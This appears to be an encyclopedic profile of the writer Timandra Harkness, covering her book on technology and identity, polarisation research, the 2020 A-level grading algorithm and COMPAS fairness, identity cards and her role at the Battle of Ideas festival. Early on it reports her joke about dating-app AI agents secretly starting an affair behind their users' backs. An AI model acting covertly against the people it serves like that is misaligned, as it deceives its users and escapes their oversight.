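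Harkness spoke to Italia about particular AI products in May 2024. Microsoft had just announced computers with a built-in assistant, and she expected people to ask it for a rejection email with the right name in it, though she hoped they would read it before sending. She also described a cartoon in which a man uses AI to turn one sentence into an eight-paragraph email, and the woman who receives it uses AI to turn it back into one sentence. The founder of the dating app Bumble had suggested that users' AI agents might date each other first, to save users the preliminary chat. Harkness imagined the two agents starting an affair behind the humans' backs. She could not see why anyone would have AI get to know someone for them when that was the point of dating.

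### Opponents as enemies

In her account of political hostility, Harkness draws on Chris Bail, an American sociologist who runs the Polarization Lab at Duke University. Bail had suspected that echo chambers, online circles where people mostly meet views like their own, were to blame, and he expected a wider range of views to make people more moderate. His experiments suggested the opposite. In a passage from Harkness's book that Italia read out, Bail says that leaving the echo chamber produced "a vicious competition of identities".

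His published results differ more by party than that. In 2018, Bail and his colleagues reported on 1,652 American Twitter users. They had paid some of them to spend a month following an automated account that retweeted politicians and commentators from the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account moved slightly to the left, but the shift was too small to rule out chance.

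The identity explanation comes from Bail's 2021 book, *Breaking the Social Media Prism*. *How Tech Reform Diminishes Us*, in The New Atlantis, quotes Bail as writing that lukewarm partisans who meet opposing views "experience stepping outside their echo chamber as an attack upon their identity". This is a plausible reading of what his participants told him, but the experiment did not test it directly.

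Other experiments also disagree about what happens when people see more from the opposing side or less from their own. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (2022), compare Bail's result with a two-month experiment on Facebook in which news from the opposing side made people less hostile. The results may differ because that experiment used news outlets, while Bail used politicians and commentators. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), cut the amount of like-minded content that 23,377 users saw by about a third during the 2020 American election. The reduction had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes.

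Harkness has stronger evidence for what Bail calls false polarisation, the belief that the other side is more extreme and hostile than it is. The campaign group More in Common found in 2019 that Democrats and Republicans each imagined almost twice as many extremists on the other side as there were. She adds that people now identify less with a party but take politics more personally. Quoting from memory, she said that about half of Leave voters and perhaps three quarters of Remain voters would not want their child to marry someone who had voted the other way on Brexit.

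Bail's later work fits awkwardly with her title. He and his colleagues built a chat app on which Democrats and Republicans discussed a divisive issue anonymously, and reported in 2023 that the conversations made them less polarised. This supports her view that displays of identity cause the harm, but the researchers reduced polarisation by changing the technology. *Online Intergroup Polarization Across Political Fault Lines* (2021), a review of earlier studies, also suggests that technology plays a part. It reports that contact with opponents tends to moderate people's views in person but not online, where algorithms that reward sharing may favour content that makes users angry.

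### Recognition, design and habit

A need for recognition explains some online behaviour well. In a 2021 study, Björn Lindström and colleagues analysed more than a million social media posts and found that people timed their posting much as animals work for food, posting sooner when likes had been coming in faster. This is consistent with Harkness's view.

But posting is a small part of what people do online. Fredrik deBoer's 2025 essay *Sometimes Things Get Worse* quotes another writer's observation that most of what people consume on TikTok, YouTube and Meta's services "is not social at all. It's just media." The companies work hard to choose the next video so that users keep watching. Italia gave an unintended example when she told Harkness that she could happily let YouTube show her contemporary dance all night. No one is recognising her while she watches. Harkness could answer that a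 well-chosen feed feels like recognition, and she does list personalised feeds alongside likes and replies. But it is hard to think of any use of a phone that wouldn't count as seeking recognition if watching a stranger dance does.

Experiments on how much people use social media favour design and habit as explanations. For three months around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmically ranked one. Those users spent substantially less time on the platforms, though their need for recognition had presumably not changed. In an experiment published in 2022, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song offered people a tool to limit their own screen time. Many used it, and the economists estimated that self-control problems caused 31 per cent of social media use.

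The second result is harder for Harkness to answer. In *Technology - STILL not the problem*, a post for the July 2025 paperback, she accepts that technology shapes how people live, giving the example of the bicycle, which let working-class people find partners further from home. She replies that the technology people have "evolves in response to what we want from it". The people in the experiment wanted to use their phones less, but advertisers pay for most of these services, so the services evolve to hold attention.

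In *An addiction* (2026), Mandy Brown uses the work of the science fiction writer Joanna Russ to explain why endless scrolling is profitable. Russ considered talk about technology an addiction, and Brown extends the idea to scrolling. Russ wrote that the perfect stimulus for making a profit satisfies a need "only briefly or partially" and makes it worse. Harkness made a similar point when she told Italia that social media lets users control a great deal but never everything, since people who were fully satisfied would have no reason to return. Russ would have agreed with the title of Harkness's book, since she thought complaints about technology were really about capitalism.

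In the Spiked extract, Harkness illustrates the same problem by suggesting that the modern home is like *Wolf Hall*, Hilary Mantel's novel of the Tudor court, full of servants whose true loyalty is to other masters. She contrasts this with the hope that machines will free everyone for politics and philosophy, as slaves did for the citizens of ancient Athens. She also writes of an "asymmetric world" in which a few organisations collect everyone's data for their own purposes. In February 2026, in the podcast *Technology Isn't the Problem… We Are*, she discussed both what authoritarian governments could do with such data and the spread of facial recognition, which identifies people in the street whether or not they crave attention.

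Her case is stronger on politics than on screen time. Levi Boxell, Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that polarisation had grown most among older Americans, who used the internet least. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a bare platform where 500 users, simulated by a language model, could only post, repost and follow. The users formed partisan camps, and a tenth of them collected more than three quarters of the followers. Showing unfamiliar posts chronologically spread the followers more evenly but left the camps intact, and slightly strengthened the link between extreme views and influence.

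So a platform can be bad without a clever algorithm. But Larooij and Törnberg blame the way reposting and following reinforce each other, which is a matter of design. Their simulated users had party loyalties written into their profiles and no sense of self to protect, yet they still formed camps.

### Courage and hope

The last two chapters are called "Rescuing the Person from the Personalised Century" and "Courage and Hope". Harkness wants people to recover the confidence to act, make mistakes and take responsibility for the results. She adds in the 2025 post that "there is no app for that". She thinks recognition should come from other people in everyday life, where everyone has to accept that others have views and feelings too. She suggests that people imagine themselves on their deathbed. In her view, few would want to look back on an online persona, and most would prefer to have raised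 kind children or written a song that outlives them.

She also wants people to notice what is missing from their personalised menus, and to accept a messier and riskier life to find it. Friends matter because they can see things that are missing from a person's profile. A friend may tell someone that she is behaving badly, or that she could be good at something she has never tried. Harkness told Italia that nobody gets this from people who see them exactly as they see themselves.

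This is sensible advice, but it is hardest to follow for the people who have the least confidence. The screen-time experiment suggests that many would welcome practical help as well. Harkness writes that social media is not the first habit people have found hard to break, and tells doubters to ask the brewers of ancient Sumer. Beer is an odd example to support her argument, since governments have long known that its price and the opening hours of pubs affect how much people drink.

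The book seems to have had few independent reviews, if any. The bookseller The Nile prints nine tributes under the heading "Critics Review", but the publisher collected them as endorsements. One is from Michael Blastland, who presented *The Human Zoo* when Harkness was its reporter, and another is from the psychologist Pete Etchells, whose book she recommends in the 2025 post. The philosopher Tom Chatfield praises her for putting technology in its historical context. He also told Cal Flyn of Five Books that there are "no neutral tools", and that people shape their tools and are then shaped by them. That view is closer to what Harkness conceded in 2025 than to her book's title.

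## Journalism, the Battle of Ideas and public roles to 2026

Harkness has written for newspapers and magazines since the 1997 column prize. On her website, she mentions articles on cars of the future for Telegraph Motoring, big data for *Newsweek* and the future workplace for the accountants' body ACCA, along with opera reviews and text for science exhibitions. Her most substantial articles are about what institutions do with people's data, and her best example was the A-level grades of 2020.

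She wrote about the A-level results twice. In an article for UnHerd, a British opinion site, published on 18 August, the day after the government abandoned the algorithm, Harkness (2020) went through the statistics. Later that year, in *A level results* for BBC Science Focus, she used the same case to ask which decisions people should give to algorithms.

### Grading an exam that nobody sat

Ofqual compared 11 algorithms for keeping grades from drifting upwards, according to *Short Cuts* in the London Review of Books. Ofqual chose one that fitted the teachers' rankings to each school's past results.

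In an invented example, 30 pupils at a school took chemistry over the previous three years, and 3 of them got an A, 9 a B, 12 a C and 6 a D. In the same proportions, this year's class of ten gets one A, three Bs, four Cs and two Ds. Ofqual also adjusted for the class's earlier results, mainly in GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16, and made a second adjustment to keep national results close to those of past years. If neither adjustment changes anything here, the teachers' ranking decides which pupil gets which grade.

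| Rank in class | Teachers' prediction | Algorithm's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | A | B |
| 3 and 4 | B | B |
| 5 | B | C |
| 6, 7 and 8 | C | C |
| 9 and 10 | C | D |

Four of the ten get less than their teachers predicted. The real proportion was also about 40 per cent of grades. (The Science Focus article makes it 40 per cent of students, which is a different figure, because most students take three A-levels and so had three chances of a lower grade.)

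The top pupil cannot get an A*, however good she is, because nobody at the school has had one in three years. If strong GCSE results had earned the class an extra B, it would have gone to the pupil ranked fifth, even if those results were someone else's. Harkness thought this was more like buying car insurance than taking an exam, since insurers also set prices by what similar people have done.

A real class of ten would have escaped some of this, because Ofqual gave weight to teachers' predictions in classes of fewer than about 15 pupils and used only those predictions in the smallest classes. Teachers' predictions tend to be generous. The exception helped private schools most, because small classes and less popular subjects such as Ancient Greek are more common there.

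Guy Nason, a statistician at Imperial College London, told Harkness that Ofqual had treated the rankings as if they were correct. Ofqual did not allow ties. The teachers in the invented class may have been unable to separate the fourth and fifth pupils, but one gets a B and the other a C.

He also objected to how Ofqual had tested the algorithm. The usual method is to run it on an earlier year and compare its grades with the real ones. But teachers had not ranked their pupils in 2019, so Ofqual took the ranking from the 2019 exam results, which it was trying to predict. Harkness compares this to forecasting a horse race using the finishing order.

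Even with that advantage, the algorithm got the exact grade right for only about two thirds of pupils in history and a quarter in Italian. In maths, 3 per cent of grades were at least two grades out, which would affect some 2,700 of the roughly 90,000 people who take the A-level each year. Exam grades are also inexact. In 2018, Ofqual published estimates that pupils' grades matched those a senior examiner would have given about 96 per cent of the time in maths, but little more than half the time in some humanities subjects. A fair assessment would compare the algorithm's errors with those in exam grading, though pupils who sit an exam at least have some influence on the result.

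Harkness was careful about the charge that the algorithm punished state schools. State school pupils usually fall further short of their predicted grades in ordinary years too. Teachers may give a pupil the benefit of the doubt to help her get a university offer, but they have less room for optimism at a school where most pupils already get an A or A*. Many of the protesters might have been just as disappointed by a real exam. The Institute for Government's *Four things government must learn from the A-level algorithm fiasco* identifies high performers at weak schools and pupils at fast-improving schools as those with the strongest grievance.

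Some of this was avoidable. In March 2020 the Royal Statistical Society offered Ofqual two experts, one of them Nason. Ofqual wanted them to agree not to comment publicly on the model for five years, and the society refused. Harkness belonged to the society and relied heavily on its criticisms, but the episode still supports her view that outsiders should be able to inspect such a model's assumptions before it affects anyone.

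### Prejudice engines

Harkness calls algorithms "prejudice engines" because they judge people by what others did before them. In the BBC Science Focus article, she illustrates her point about groups and individuals with A-level physics. About four in five physics students are boys, but most boys don't study physics, since all the sciences together make up only a fifth of A-level entries. Similarly, nine out of ten murderers are men, but no court would convict a man on that basis.

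Courts do use group predictions for other purposes. American judges and parole boards have used a risk score called COMPAS to estimate who will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the score wrongly rated black offenders as high risk more often than white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that the score did not use race. Harkness concludes that a fair algorithm is mathematically impossible in an unfair world.

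A numerical example shows what is right about Harkness's claim. Suppose that 50 of every 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 of every 100 in another. In each group, a tool flags 80 per cent of the people who reoffend, and 80 per cent of the people it flags reoffend. It wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not have reoffended, or 20 per cent, and 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5 per cent. The tool is equally accurate for both groups by two reasonable measures, but it is four times as likely to wrongly flag someone in the first group who would not have reoffended. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2016. Harkness's claim is a little too strong, since a designer can satisfy one definition of fairness by giving up another, but somebody has to choose between them.

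That is why she thinks the subject is too important to leave to statisticians. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm" for the grades. Harkness replied that the program had done what Ofqual designed it to do, and the Institute for Government also blamed people rather than the algorithm.

### Doubt, conviction and identity cards

In *Skepticism won't save you*, an UnHerd article about Adam Kucharski's book *Proof*, Harkness (2025) asks what it takes to convince people. Kucharski is a mathematician who helped to advise the British government during the Covid pandemic. Harkness writes that standards such as "beyond reasonable doubt" and statistical significance are tools people invented to settle particular questions with the evidence and time they had. Doctors use defibrillators without fully understanding why they work. But knowing that two things go together only helps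 to predict more of the same, and people need to understand causes to make something new.

Kucharski found that friends and relatives who were hesitant about vaccines had different reasons, and that he could persuade them only by listening and then answering each person's doubts. Harkness contrasts this with telling people that "the evidence is clear", which she says tends to backfire. That goes too far as a general rule. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues reported in 2022 that most Czech adults in their study greatly underestimated how many doctors trusted the Covid vaccines. Simply telling people the actual figure raised vaccination by about 4 percentage points, and the effect lasted for months. An appeal to authority can therefore work if it corrects a mistake about what the authorities think.

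She mainly argues against fatalism. She borrows from Bertolt Brecht's poem "In Praise of Doubt", in which he attacks both people who never doubt and people who doubt to avoid making a decision. Her example of the limits of proof is Abraham Lincoln, who admired Euclid and used proof by contradiction to argue against slavery. Lincoln reasoned that if lighter skin gives a man the right to enslave another, then the first person he meets with skin lighter than his own may enslave him. The argument is sound, but slavery continued until a war ended it. Harkness concludes that nobody can prove in advance that enough people will change their minds, so "at some point, you just have to act on the strength of your conviction." She does not say how to recognise that point, which matters because people with bad causes also have convictions.

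According to UnHerd's author page, she followed this with "Britain's migration crackdown is coming for everyone" on 22 June 2025 and "Do London's power outages spell disaster?" on 15 July. In September she wrote for UnHerd (2025) about digital identity cards, on the day Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a national scheme that would at first be compulsory only for adults starting a new job.

Harkness thought Starmer was being open about something already happening. Conservative governments had mostly denied wanting identity cards while joining up different departments' records on each citizen. She understood why officials wanted linked records, given how easily private companies track people across websites. She saw that linking the cards to illegal working would divide opponents on the right, who disliked showing papers but wanted stricter borders.

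She objected that a single database would attract hackers, and that a government could use it to interfere in people's lives as well as to identify them, for instance by refusing them housing or restricting their travel. Even voters who trust the present government cannot choose who will inherit its powers. She cited the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the conviction of hundreds of innocent sub-postmasters. That case illustrates the danger of trusting computer records better than the danger of identity cards, though a national scheme would give officials many more records to rely on.

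The article ends by suggesting that Starmer may have helped opponents, because an open proposal gave them something to attack. A petition against the scheme had already passed a million signatures. In January 2026 the government dropped the plan to make the new ID compulsory for workers, but kept its plans for digital right-to-work checks.

### The Academy of Ideas and its critics

Harkness has also debated technology for at least a decade at the Battle of Ideas, the annual festival of the Academy of Ideas. Claire Fox founded the Academy, a debating organisation, in 2000 as the Institute of Ideas. It has held the festival since 2005 under the slogan "Free speech allowed", and also runs a summer school and Debating Matters, a competition for sixth-formers. The 2018 festival brought more than 400 speakers to the Barbican arts centre in London. In her introduction to that year's programme, Fox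 complained that people retreated into echo chambers or tried to silence their opponents. She wanted speakers to test their ideas in public, and promised that some of the sharpest points would come from the audience.

Critics have focused more on the organisers' political background. Fox had belonged to the Revolutionary Communist Party, a small Trotskyist group that the sociologist Frank Furedi helped to found and that dissolved in the 1990s. She was co-publisher of its magazine, *Living Marxism*, later *LM*, which closed in 2000 after the broadcaster ITN won a libel case over an article about ITN's reporting from a Bosnian Serb camp. In a 2003 *Guardian* column, George Monbiot argued that former party members had moved from the far left to a libertarianism friendly to big business, and still worked together through new organisations. Jenny Turner examined the same history in the *London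 Review of Books* in 2010. Other *LM* veterans started the magazine Spiked, which later ran an extract from Harkness's second book. Its writers have dismissed talk of a coordinated network as a conspiracy theory.

The 2018 programme contains evidence for both sides. Furedi spoke in two of the four keynote debates on the Saturday, and the organisers thanked the Ayn Rand Institute and the libertarian magazine *Reason*. But the speakers also included the Labour MP Stephen Kinnock, a policy officer from the Runnymede Trust, which campaigns for racial equality, and the director of Population Matters. This guest list rebuts the charge that the festival excludes other views, but it doesn't resolve a suspicion about who chooses the questions.

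A committee of volunteer session producers put together the 2018 Battle of Ideas programme. Harkness produced one session and co-produced another, but was not among the five staff members named in the programme. Her part in the festival does not indicate her own politics, since its producers and speakers disagree with one another in public.

### From blockchain to drones

The Battle of Ideas festival announced Harkness as a speaker in four sessions in October 2016, on big data, blockchain, comedy and censorship, and ethical AI. She was also the first guest on its preview podcast, *Battle Cry*, where she talked about her first book. In 2017 she took part in sessions on data in political campaigns, technology in the NHS and automation's threat to jobs, and in 2018 she took part in one on sex robots, though it is unclear whether she spoke or chaired.

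In 2018 she also spoke in "If data runs the world, who is in control?", alongside Carl Miller of the think tank Demos and two other panellists. She produced the session with Sandy Starr, who chaired it. That afternoon she produced and chaired "Drones: will they ever take off?".

The drone panel had a flight physicist, a drone researcher who sat on a government advisory group, an education technology entrepreneur, and the safety director of NATS, which runs much of Britain's air traffic control. NATS was the session's partner, according to the Battle of Ideas recording. Nobody on the panel came from a privacy group, although the topics in the session's description included ethics, safety and whether a fear of risk would keep drones on the ground. Two months later, reported drone sightings closed Gatwick airport and disrupted the journeys of about 140,000 passengers.

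The festival returned to drones on 18 October 2026, at Church House in Westminster. Harkness's Battle of Ideas speaker page lists the session but does not give her role. The questions had changed a good deal in eight years. *Are drones ready for take-off?* mentions drones carrying blood for the NHS in London, Amazon trials in County Durham and Ukrainian attacks deep inside Russia. Hobbyists must now pass an online theory test to fly anything over 100 grams.

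### Asking other people about AI

In most of her public appearances on AI, Harkness has been the chair. Since 2016 she has chaired the Data Debates, a series of panel discussions run by the British Library and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. More recently, she chaired a panel for the British Library's *AI Debate* on whether AI will make people happier.

Harkness had more room for her own opinions at the Hay Festival's *AI: Nothing to Fear?* (2024). She and Mark Stevenson, a writer and adviser who calls himself a reluctant futurist, discussed AI with the environmentalist Martin Wright. The organisers, not Harkness, advertised the subject as a choice between a looming apocalypse and a golden age.

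Harkness does not appear to have said clearly whether she thinks AI could cause a catastrophe. Her closest remark, made at an earlier Battle of Ideas and recorded in *The robots are coming* by the film-making charity WORLDwrite, was that people's ideas of what robots could do are not nearly ambitious enough. Her 2024 forecast that identity would shape Western societies more than AI also suggests that she was not expecting a disaster, but in neither case did she indicate how likely she thought one was.

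She has been more definite about present uses. In a 2020 BBC Science Focus article she wrote, "Algorithms never predict the future. Humans predict the future", because people choose the data and decide whether past patterns will continue. She also thought that machine learning was good at finding patterns, for example in medical scans, but could not understand the context of a task and was bad at working out causes. That was a fair description of most systems then, but it is out of date for the general-purpose models of 2026, which can propose a cause, write the code to test it and revise the idea when the test fails. Her point about responsibility does not depend on the software being weak, and arguably matters more as it improves.

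Harkness has offered principles for regulation but no detailed programme. She wants institutions to be open about the goals and assumptions in their algorithms, and people without mathematical training to argue about them. She has not set out, for example, which systems should need a licence or who should inspect them.

### Statistics, authors and philosophy

Harkness was a founder member of the Royal Statistical Society's data ethics and governance section, according to her Debating Matters biography. In 2024 she joined the society's council, its board of trustees, and became chair of the editorial board of *Significance*, which had published her article on the public's faith in numbers twelve years earlier. She has also been a visiting fellow at the University of Winchester's Centre for Information Rights.

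Her speaker page also lists her as a trustee of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects money for writers when other people copy their work. The post connects her to a dispute about AI, since the society has been working with publishers' organisations on a licence for companies that want to train generative AI on books and articles.

She is also listed as a speaker at the Budapest Summit of Mathias Corvinus Collegium, a Hungarian college to which Viktor Orbán's government gave large shareholdings. The event took place in 2024 or later, since her speaker biography mentions her seat on the statistical society's council.

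Harkness returned to university alongside this work, starting philosophy at Birkbeck, University of London, in 2021 and completing a master's degree in 2023. According to her website biography, she is still at Birkbeck, researching for an MRes (a master's degree by research).
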